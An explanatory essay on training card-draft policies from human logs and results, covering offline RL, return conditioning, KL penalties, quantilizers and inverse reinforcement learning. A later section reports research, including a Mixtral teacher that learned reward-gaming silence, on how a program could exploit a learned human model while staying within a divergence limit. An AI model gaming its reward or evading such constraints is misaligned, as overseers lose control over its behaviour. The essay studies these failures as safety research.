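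| Task | Cloning | Offline reinforcement learning, untuned | Offline reinforcement learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 71.0% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |
| Pen | 73.0% | 64.0% | 74.1% |
| Relocate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Kumar and colleagues gave cloning a slight advantage by reporting its best result during training. Even so, the untuned offline reinforcement learning method did worse than cloning on every task where either succeeded, and the gains from tuning are small compared with the variation between runs. Switching from cloning to offline reinforcement learning without careful tuning may well produce a worse policy.

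Draft logs pose a problem that the robot experiments avoid, because a card's win rate partly reflects who chose it. Rigaux and Kashima train a model to estimate a deck's win rate from a partial draft, which is close to the estimate this approach needs. But the model forecasts how similar drafts usually end, which is different from the effect of changing one pick, and the results are also noisy.

### Why imitating winners copies luck

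A builder can avoid estimating action values in two ways. One is to train a model to imitate only the drafts that went well. The other, called *return conditioning*, is to train on every draft with the result as an extra input, then set that input to a win when predicting a pick. Both methods turn the problem back into ordinary prediction.

In the three-card example, suppose the builder keeps only drafts that reached seven wins. A deck does so about 13.6% of the time after a pick of A, 18.0% after B and 11.1% after C. The card's share among the successful drafts is proportional to its popularity multiplied by its success rate:

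- A: 50% × 13.6% = 6.8%
- B: 30% × 18.0% = 5.4%
- C: 20% × 11.1% = 2.2%

These add up to 14.4%, so the successful drafts contain A 47% of the time, B 37% and C 15%. A clone that samples from them wins 54.8% of its games, barely more than the 54.5% for a clone that copies everyone. Its top choice is still A, because many people took A and some of them got lucky. Dividing each share by the card's original popularity would remove this effect and put B first, but that amounts to estimating how often each card succeeds, which brings back the problem of rare cards.

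*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives a case where the shortcut leads to a poor policy. An agent can choose a safe option that always gives a reward of 1, or one of two gambles, and each choice makes up a third of the records. One of the gambles gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among records with a reward of 1, two-thirds are of the safe option and one-third are of that gamble. A policy that copies them averages 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17, while always choosing the safe option would give 1. More data doesn't help, because the selected records never include the gamble's losses.

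Their remedy, ESPER, sorts records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict chance events, then replaces each record's result with its group's average. In the gambling case, all the records of one gamble can share a group, whose average reflects the losses. The researchers also tested ESPER on Connect Four against a partly random opponent and on the puzzle game 2048, with scores scaled so that 1 is the best possible average. Return conditioning scored 0.80 in Connect Four and 0.57 in 2048, a method based on action values scored 0.61 and 0.70, and ESPER scored 0.99 and 0.81. Return conditioning therefore isn't always worse than estimating action values, but in both games it scored well below what the data allowed.

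Return conditioning works better where chance plays little part, because a sequence of actions that succeeded once will succeed again. Paster and colleagues note that most standard tests involved little chance, which hid the problem. Chance plays a large part in drafts, where packs are random, decks are shuffled and opponents are unknown.

### Action values or best moves as labels

Even a correct label omits how much worse the other choices are, which action values show. In the three-card example, the label "B" doesn't show that taking A loses three points and taking C loses five. In another pack, the wrong card might lose fifteen.

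In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games on Lichess but replaced the players' moves with estimated results as the training labels. The chess engine Stockfish 16 spent 0.05 seconds on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. The largest network learned to predict these estimates and, without searching ahead, played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people.

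The researchers used a smaller network to compare three kinds of label: the value of every move, the value of the position, and Stockfish's best move alone. They call training on the best move behavioural cloning, though the moves come from an engine. With labels from the same million games, the network trained on move values solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, and the one trained on best moves solved 65.7%. The move-value network also finished 492 rating points ahead of the best-move network in a tournament.

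About half of that lead came from having more data, since each position supplies one best move but around 30 action values. When every network trained on 40 million examples, the lead fell to 252 points. The network trained on position values did about as well as the one trained on action values. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that a clone trained on the engine's probabilities for all moves would close most of the remaining gap.

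Because an engine supplied all the labels, the experiment provides no evidence about how to handle human mistakes. It suggests, however, that a log of single choices is a poor source of information even when every choice is right. Producing the engine's labels took the equivalent of about 8,900 days on one processor. Drafting has no engine that could produce such labels, and a network trained on them would reproduce the engine's errors, much as a network trained on a person's choices reproduces that person's errors.

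### Language models that learn from checked answers

When a maths problem has a known answer, a program can check a language model's attempts, and the model can learn from them. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model called R1-Zero without examples of human reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes the fixed rules used to reward the model. It received rewards for correct answers, checked by matching the known answer or running code, and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

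R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American school maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It reached 86.7% when the model's most common answer from several attempts was used, which is the same voting idea applied to one model's answers.

Although its name suggests a parallel with AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero started from a trained model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) stresses that this model, DeepSeek-V3, had already learned to predict large amounts of text, much of it written by people. The initial 15.6% came from that imitation. A language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer, so there would be almost nothing to reward.

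*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. The rewards did not depend on whether the text was readable. For the next model, R1, the company collected thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning and trained on those first. It also found that smaller models improved more from imitating a large model's reasoning than from the same reinforcement learning. Imitation can therefore work better when a much stronger demonstrator is available.

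Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton expect this kind of experience to dwarf human data in other areas too. AlphaProof's results support their view for tasks where answers can be checked easily and exactly. Their examples from health and education are proposals, and results there would take longer to arrive and be harder to interpret.

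### When results are missing, rare or misleading

Many tasks have no simulator, and trying things out in the world can be slow or dangerous. Silver and Sutton suggest that a system could learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of its actions, and keep correcting it as it acts. A drafting program could in principle do this by playing on Arena. But it would need about 2,200 games with each card before the three-point difference between A and B was twice its typical error, and a new set would probably arrive before it had tested many cards. A world model built only from old logs needs no new games, but its predictions about cards that players rarely took are guesses.

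Results are also sparse. All 45 picks of a draft share one record of wins and losses. AlphaGo's developers met the same problem when they trained a network to predict winners from human games. Successive positions were nearly identical and had the same result, so the network memorised games. Its squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They solved this by generating 30 million new games and using one position from each.

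A draft log can't grow that way, and Ward's whole collection covers only about four million drafts. But the AlphaGo Zero researchers later found a remedy that works with a fixed log. They trained one network to predict both moves and winners, with a low weight on the winners, and the error on new human games fell to 0.185. Predicting the recorded moves helped the network learn from the results, even though that task didn't involve judging whether the moves were good.

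Another remedy is to give small rewards along the way. One of da Costa Cunha and colleagues' reward schemes adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) after each step, where Φ scores the current situation and γ discounts later rewards. In a draft, Φ could be an expert's rating of the pool. With γ = 1, the intermediate scores cancel, so the added rewards sum to the final score minus the initial one. If the builder sets the final score to zero, this sum is the same for every draft, because every draft starts with an empty pool. The expert's ratings can then speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

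The hardest objection to answer is that a measured result may not be what people want. In Go, winning is the goal, so a program that finds an unexpected way to win has played well. Silver and Sutton propose rewarding a health assistant for measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. But an assistant rewarded only for steps might push an injured person to keep walking. They accept that a single fixed measure isn't enough, so they propose a reward that combines several measurements and changes in response to the user's feedback, which lets people correct it when it goes wrong.

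That would catch the walker's injury, because the walker can complain. It works less well when the harm appears years later or the user doesn't notice it, and it makes the system depend on human judgement again. Silver and Sutton would reply that judging a result after experiencing it is easier than judging an action in advance. This is often true, as with the cake, but a drafter who has just lost three games is hardly better able than before to say which of the 45 picks was the mistake.

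## The view that human choices should guide learning from results

A program that learns only from results has little evidence about cards that people rarely take, so a few lucky games can make a bad card look excellent. Human picks help because most of the cards that drafters ignore are bad. On this view, a program should start from what people do and move away from it only as far as the results justify.

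One approach uses human choices only as a starting point for learning from results, as AlphaGo's developers did. Another penalises the policy for departing from human behaviour, either throughout training or each time it acts.

### The penalty and the policy it produces

Let h_a be the share of players who take card a, Q_a the card's action value, and π_a the new policy's probability of taking it. The policy maximises

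Σ π_a Q_a − λ · Σ π_a ln(π_a / h_a), summing over the cards in the pack.

The first sum is the expected outcome. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the policy matches the human shares and grows as the policy favours cards that people seldom take. The builder chooses λ, the penalty per unit of divergence, measured here in percentage points of win rate.

Slightly raising π_a changes this total at the rate Q_a − λ ln(π_a / h_a) − λ. At the maximum the rate must be the same for every card, since otherwise moving probability from one card to another would raise the total. So ln(π_a / h_a) equals Q_a/λ plus a constant, which gives

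π_a = h_a · exp(Q_a / λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the same derivation for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an updating of beliefs, with the original policy as the prior and the rewards as the evidence.

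In the three-card example, players take A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the action values are 54%, 57% and 52%. With λ set to 2 points, the exponential factor relative to A is 1 for A, exp(3/2) = 4.48 for B and exp(−2/2) = 0.37 for C. Multiplying these factors by the human shares gives 0.50, 1.34 and 0.07, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 26%, 70% and 4%.

| λ, in percentage points | A | B | C | Games won |
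|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (the clone) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 47% | 38% | 15% | 54.8% |
| 2 | 26% | 70% | 4% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | under 1% | over 99% | almost 0% | 57.0% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 57% |

B overtakes A if its three-point advantage exceeds λ · ln(50/30), which happens when λ is below about 5.9. So the method can correct a shared error if the action values are good enough. A less popular card needs a larger advantage. At λ = 2, a card that one player in a thousand takes must be worth 12.4 points more than A to overtake it.

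That requirement gives some protection against luck. Suppose such a card is truly worth 52%, but a lucky run raises its estimate to 67%. If it joins the other three in the pack, a policy with λ = 2 still picks it about a quarter of the time. Raising λ to 4 cuts this to 2%, but it lowers B's share from 70% to 51% in packs without a lucky card. The right λ therefore depends on how reliable the action values are.

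The penalty makes the policy worse even when the values are exact, because at any λ above zero the policy still sometimes takes A and C. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for language models, where a penalty toward an imperfect policy leaves some avoidable wrong answers. The paper's remedy is to preserve only the relative shares of the correct answers. If a model gives two correct answers 30% and 10% of the time, the new policy can give them 75% and 25% of the time and never answer wrongly. This requires a way to check which answers are correct, which drafting lacks.

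*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a choice with a human probability of exactly zero can never gain probability during learning. A neural network rarely assigns exactly zero, but a tiny probability has nearly the same effect, so a strong penalty for departing from human choices could have kept AlphaGo Zero from finding the corner sequences that professionals had overlooked.

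Robotics researchers have adapted the idea in two ways. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot learns from people who step in to correct it, imperfectly. The method limits divergence separately in every situation, so the robot can't make up for a wild movement in one place by behaving normally elsewhere. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, treating the clone as already the best policy and working out the rewards that would make it so. These rewards encourage a robot to return to situations that the demonstrations covered. In the three-card pack, they would be higher for A than for B, so they would reproduce the drafters' shared error.

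### Human-guided search in chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues tested whether a program could become stronger and still play like a person. They used the same kind of search as AlphaGo, guided by a network's move probabilities. Earlier work had shown that this search approximately maximises the expected result minus a penalty for diverging from the network, although it measures the divergence in the opposite direction. A network trained on human games therefore keeps the search close to human play, and one setting controls how close.

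For chess they used the original Maia networks, and for Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. Each search ran just 50 simulations. The table shows the setting that best predicted human moves.

| Players predicted | Agreement, network alone | Agreement, with search | Games won against the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 88.0% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 87.6% |

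The network alone was a weak opponent because it sampled its moves and so reproduced many blunders. But search still won about 86% of the chess games and 85% of the Go games when both sides sampled at the lower temperature of 0.3. Weakening the human influence raised the original win rates to 94% in chess and 96% in Go, but agreement then fell below that of the network alone.

Searching for better moves can improve predictions of what people do. Jacob and colleagues' explanation is that strong players look ahead, which a network does poorly without search. For players rated 1900 to 1999, search increased agreement with their moves by 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move, though the second figure is uncertain by about half a point. For players rated 1100 to 1199, the gain was at most 0.2 points. The strongest Maia network also plays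 hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates, so some of the improvement from search comes from correcting mistakes that the network makes and those people don't.

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, supports this explanation with much stronger players. The program, Matilda, uses the engine Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves Maia-3 rates most probable. A small additional network then adjusts Maia-3's scores for these moves, while Maia-3 stays fixed. Matilda is trained to predict the human move in recorded games, and in doing so it learns the balance between human habit and calculation that Jacob and colleagues set by hand.

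In fast games by players rated above 3000, Matilda raised agreement from 60.1% to 66.1%. Below 2800, its log loss improved by less than 1%. Maia-3 was trained on few games by elite players, but extra training data does not explain the gain on its own. A version trained on games by players rated above 2800 without Stockfish's evaluations improved the loss by only about 0.5%. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely was a tactical mistake that the human avoided.

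Carlson repeated the experiment in Go. Search barely improved predictions of strong amateurs' moves, but it reduced the loss for professionals' moves by 1.8% in 2014–15 and by 2.2% in 2025. Most of the 2014–15 games were played before professionals could study with strong programs, so the players in those games can't have been repeating moves learned from an engine. Carlson trained and tested Matilda only as a predictor, so these results don't measure how well it plays.

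Search doesn't always preserve human-like choices. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions and then added a search with 100 simulations. Agreement with the champions' moves fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, although the overall mix of moves came closer to each champion's by the researchers' own measure. They warn that search may have smoothed the mix of moves without capturing anyone's style. The setting that controlled the human influence was similar to the ones that helped Jacob and colleagues, so a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

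### Playing with people in Diplomacy

In chess and Go, a program can become very strong without knowing how people play. If two players have exactly opposed interests, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average against anyone, at least when the game is balanced. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that reward cooperation, because many conventions can work and people use only a few of them. A program that learned to talk by talking only with copies of itself would almost certainly not end up speaking English, and one that learned to drive that way might settle on its own rule for who goes first at a four-way stop.

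Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and one player's units can support another's, so winning usually requires help. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves.

For this game, Jacob and colleagues used a clone to propose up to 30 likely actions for each player every turn. Their program then simulated the turn repeatedly, moving each player's policy towards the clone's probabilities multiplied by exp(average result/λ), where results run from 0 to 1. With λ = 0.1, the program matched human orders about as often as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than the unrestrained version and agreed with human orders about 6% more often. A little imitation therefore made the program stronger, perhaps because its simulated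 neighbours behaved more like people.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added the penalty to self-play training in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their program, Diplodocus, models the players as having different values of λ, so some follow human habits closely and others pursue results. It uses a low λ for its own moves. The researchers trained two versions and compared them with earlier programs, first in games between programs and then in 200 games against a pool of 62 people. Each game in the second set had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program. An average player would score about 14%.

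| Program | Use of human play | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty throughout training | 29% | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty throughout training | 28% | 27% |
| BRBot | Trained to do well against the clone | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | not entered |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, in a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength. DORA ranked 32nd. Each program's score in games with people has a standard error of three or four points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the partner they would most want.

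The comparison with DNVI suggests that starting from human play isn't enough in such a game. DNVI began with networks trained on human games, but its play became less human during further training, and it scored about half as much as Diplodocus. BRBot's result points to a separate danger in training against clones, which blunder more than people do. BRBot probably learned to rely on mistakes that human opponents don't make.

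Drafting calls for some of the same knowledge of people. The games afterwards are between two players, but during the draft a player has to interpret what the neighbours pass. A program that had drafted only with copies of itself might learn that a strong red card arriving late means nobody upstream wants red, when human drafters could just be underrating the card.

### Limiting harm by staying close to people

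Human behaviour can also protect against a badly chosen goal. Developers often train language models to raise a score that only approximates what people want. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes the usual method as maximising that score minus a penalty for differing from a reference model, and adds that training on checkable answers is done differently.

The penalty alone gives no firm guarantee, because exp(Q/λ) has no upper limit. An action that people choose once in 100,000 times becomes the policy's most likely choice if its score is more than 11.5λ above every other action's.

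In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a stricter limit called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with a program told to make money on the stock market, which would have no reason to avoid causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible choices by score and picks at random from the best fraction q of human choices. With q = 0.5 in the three-card pack, B makes up 30 of the best 50 percentage points and A the other 20, so the quantilizer takes B 60% of the time and A 40%. It wins 55.8% of its games.

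It can't make any choice more than 1/q times as likely as people do. So if c_a is the harm from choice a, and harm is never negative,

Σ π_a c_a ≤ Σ (h_a / q) · c_a = (1/q) × the expected harm from human choices.

Suppose that one in 100,000 human trading plans would crash the market. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, even if that plan scores highest. Limiting only the average divergence from human behaviour gives much weaker protection. This quantilizer's divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, but another policy with the same divergence could crash the market about a quarter of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers Taylor's optimality theorem the important part of the work. Roughly, the theorem is that if builders know a safe policy but nothing about the harm except that it is never negative, they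 can't do better than a quantilizer.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the human record. If people often cause some harm themselves, a q of 0.1 allows up to ten times as much. The limit also has to cover whole sequences of choices, because a program that used q = 0.5 separately at each of 45 picks could make some complete drafts up to 2^45 (about 35 trillion) times as likely as people do.

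A commenter on Forethought's newsletter called training a quantilizer an open problem. For short decisions, a simple approximation is to sample several choices from a clone and keep the best. With three samples, the program takes B 66% of the time and wins about 56% of its games, and no pick becomes more than three times as likely as under the clone. This is less useful for long tasks, because if only one human plan in a million succeeds, the program would have to sample about a million plans to find a good one.

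### When the human policy is only a model

These methods all measure closeness to a learned model of people, since nobody has the exact probabilities of human choices. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a capable program could therefore stay close to the model while doing things no person would do.

Part of the problem is that divergence isn't symmetric. Training penalises a clone heavily for giving a low probability to something people do, but only lightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. If the clone gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action people never take, a policy identical to the clone has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from people.

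Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Every explanation has a counterpart that predicts the same behaviour until some new kind of event occurs, then predicts reward-seeking. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 extra bits of program, the counterpart starts with at least about a millionth of the original's weight, and evidence from before the event can't separate the two. A program can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward by any means, while its divergence from the learner stays at most about 14 (the natural logarithm of a million), however long it continues.

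More data would help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. The ideal learner can't exist in practice, so they looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, Mixtral. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They capped the total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation. (They had first tried a fixed penalty, but it was either too weak to matter or so strong that the model learned nothing.)

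With the higher cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence from the original teacher came at the start, because once the conversation was silent, the original teacher also predicted more silence. With the lower cap, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the lower-cap teacher 85% of the time and over the higher-cap teacher 89% of the time.

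A divergence of 10 corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations involves a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The experiment supports their claim that a program can exploit the model's uncertainty about people by switching to a simple, unnatural pattern. It doesn't test the theorem's other main premise, that the policies earning the most reward are simple. The harm was also mild and came from a crude reward.

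In *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a LessWrong discussion, a contributor expects the penalty to keep sentences natural but not to restrain long-term plans much. A model could write fluent paragraphs that conclude it should cheat. In another LessWrong discussion, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter suggests that the penalty could also apply to summaries of behaviour, because behaviour that looks probable word by word may look strange when summarised. The commenter notes that this would need testing.

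A quantilizer partly addresses the objection by limiting how much a program can amplify the clone's mistakes. If the clone gives a silent conversation a probability of one in 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 over whole conversations produces one at most once in 2,200. It doesn't remove the mistakes, and its guarantee about harm applies to the clone's behaviour rather than people's.

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the model of human choices. Their imitator keeps every model of people that is still plausible, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Suppose one plausible model of drafters gives picks A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The imitator uses 50%, 20% and 20%, and asks for help the other 10% of the time. As long as the plausible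 models include the true human policy, a policy that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the human policy. Requests for help also become rarer over time.

They had no practical way to build such an imitator. They suggested approximating it with several models, but hesitated to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic. The caution also lowers the starting probability of B, the best card in this example, and in general it would rule out any move that people would never make, however good.

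## Is an odd choice a mistake, a different aim or better knowledge?

Suppose a player opens a pack and takes a weaker rare card over a strong common one. The log records the pick but not the reason for it. The player may have overrated the rare, or known it was weak and wanted to own it. They may have passed so many good cards in the common's colour that they expected to see few more. Or the rare may suit how they draft and play, so they win more games with it than they would with the common.

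A builder who knew why the player made the pick would treat each case differently. An assistant meant to help people win shouldn't copy a misjudgement or a pick made to fill out a collection. If the player acted on something they remembered, the label is right but the clone's input lacks that information. If the rare suits this player, the label may be right for them but wrong for most others.

### Rare picks on Draftsim

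Ward and colleagues studied *Core Set 2019*. Each pack in that set has 11 commons, three uncommons and one scarcer card, which is a rare in seven packs out of eight and a mythic in the rest. Their program that always took the rarest card matched people's picks about eight percentage points more often than random picking did. This is weak evidence that people overvalue rarity, because some rares are strong cards and the program also used colour to break ties.

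The two programs that predicted picks best overall did slightly worse than the others on cards that an expert had rated weak or strong. Ward and colleagues think this is most likely because many players used their first or second pick to take weak rares over stronger commons and uncommons. A simpler program, which counted how often people took one card before another, reproduced this habit.

Every set has a few cards that are poor in drafts but sought after for other formats. Players call taking one of these cards *raredrafting*, and it can make sense for someone who keeps the cards. People apparently did it on Draftsim too, although nobody keeps cards there.

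This makes it less likely that users picked the card because they wanted to own it, but doesn't rule that out. Some users may have been rehearsing for drafts in which they would keep their picks, and others may have carried over a habit. Ward and colleagues also mention that some users may have clicked at random or drafted badly on purpose to explore the set. They inferred the habit from a dip in accuracy and didn't ask anyone about it. "Weak" also means only that an expert gave the card a low rating, and the expert could have been wrong about some cards. These data therefore don't fully support Brooks's penalty on rare cards, which treats the whole preference as an error.

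### The same picks under opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer can work out what people want from what they do, without knowing how rational they are. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner. The *reward*, R, scores each choice in each situation by how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns a reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

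Take a player who picks the rare from every pack. At least three pairs fit this behaviour perfectly:

| Type of player | Reward for the rare | Reward for other cards | Planner | Advice that serves the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the card with the highest reward | Take the rare |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the card with the lowest reward | Take anything else |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the rare whatever the reward | None |

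Any reward fits any behaviour, since one can always define a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed picks. Watching the player for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer knows what the player would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second and third pairs, absurd as they seem, because all three pairs in the table are close to the simplest that fit the player's picks. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Suppose a program produces a pair most people would find reasonable, for example that the player wants to win but overrates rares by a certain amount. With a short addition, the program can apply the planner to the reward to produce the player's picks, and another short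 addition turns those picks into any of the three pairs. The same reasoning works from any starting pair, including the simplest one that fits, so each of the three needs a program only slightly longer than the shortest.

The reasonable explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would include many details like that.

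This last step is an informal argument, presented as a conjecture. The rest is proved, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable explanation would only tie with the absurd ones on simplicity. Simplicity also can't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it adds almost nothing to the program's length.

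People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One example is "Drafters usually want to win." This assumption rules out the anti-rational player, but it doesn't explain the rare pick, because a player can want to win and also want the card.

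An assistant that tries to serve the player's goal needs to know which of the three pairs is right, but a practice opponent doesn't, since all three predict the same picks. Working out the goal is harder when the player's beliefs are also unknown. In a poker example from the same paper, Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants the money and judges Bob's hand by the odds. Or she may be calling because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the one hand that beats hers.

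### What noisy choices reveal about a goal

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward from behaviour. It usually relies on the assumption of *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, which is that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that a person chooses a in situation s is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)), summing over the available choices b.

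Here Q(s, a) is the value of the choice to that person, including what follows from it, and β measures how consistently the person takes the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always takes the best one. For any two options x and y, the formula gives

ln(P(x) / P(y)) = β · (Q(x) − Q(y)),

so an observer who knows β can turn choice shares into differences in value.

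Suppose that when players choose between two commons whose win rates differ by two percentage points, 73% take the better one. Since ln(73/27) is about 1, β is about 0.5 per point. Now take a pack in which players win 54% of their games after taking the rare and 57% after taking the common. If players cared only about winning, and judged rares as well as they judge commons, 18% would take the rare. If 73% take it instead, they are choosing as if its win rate were two points higher than the common's, when it is three points lower, which leaves a gap of five points to explain.

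Players would choose this way if they judged the rare correctly but considered owning it worth five points of win rate, or if they didn't care about owning it but overrated it by five points. A mixture would fit the picks equally well, such as valuing ownership at three points and overrating the rare by two. The picks determine only the total, and more picks of the same kind would just measure it more precisely.

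Even the randomness in the formula has more than one interpretation. Economists use the same formula in a field called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares that field with the machine-learning work. In the economists' version, people always choose the option that is best for them, but the researcher can't see part of each option's value. If the unseen parts follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choice shares are the same as under noisy rationality. The 27% who passed over the better common could therefore have made a mistake or had a reason that the log omits.

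Inferring a goal can still be useful, even if nobody has established why each person chose as they did. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. It is harder to tell how wrong the inferred goal can be when people don't behave quite as the formula assumes.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) report a pessimistic result and an optimistic one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The pessimistic result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of recorded actions, they can construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as they like to the assumed model, but whose goal the observer infers with a squared error of more than half the largest error possible. They do this by changing the person's behaviour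 only at the recorded actions, and they concede that such a case is unlikely in practice.

The optimistic answer requires people's choices to respond to their goals in a regular way. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) · D,

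where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real behaviour and the assumed behaviour, and c is larger when choices depend more sharply on the goal. Halving the error in the model of people then halves the limit on the error in the goal.

To test this on people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten of them playing *Lunar Lander*, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumes near-perfect play could therefore mistake the crash site for the target. As the researchers gradually replaced that assumption with a clone of the ten players, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, and the researchers also used the clone in place of the real players when they measured the error.

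Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how that study measures error. A tiny reward for winning and a tiny reward for losing are numerically close, but they lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two rewards rank all possible policies. They prove that, by this measure, an arbitrarily small error in the assumptions about how a person behaves can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. The same is true of a small error about how much the person discounts the future or what their actions lead to.

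The discounting result has a fairly simple explanation. As with the step-by-step rewards in da Costa Cunha and colleagues' simulator, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a person's reward doesn't change their best policy, whatever the situation score Φ. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour whether the reward contains such a term, or how large it is. If the observer's value of the discount factor γ is wrong by 0.01, the terms no longer cancel, leaving 0.01 · Φ(s′), which can outweigh everything else in the reward if Φ is large enough.

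A wrong β does less damage, because it scales all the differences in value by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. In the draft example, assuming β = 1 instead of 0.5 would put the rare one point ahead of the common instead of two. It would still lower the estimate of how much players give up to own a rare from five points to four. The other three points come from measured win rates, which don't depend on β.

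These failures are worst cases over every possible reward. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed. A builder modeling drafters could assume that the goal is win rate plus a fixed bonus for each rare, that players judge all cards equally well, and that β is the same for rares and commons. That leaves one unknown number, which the picks determine.

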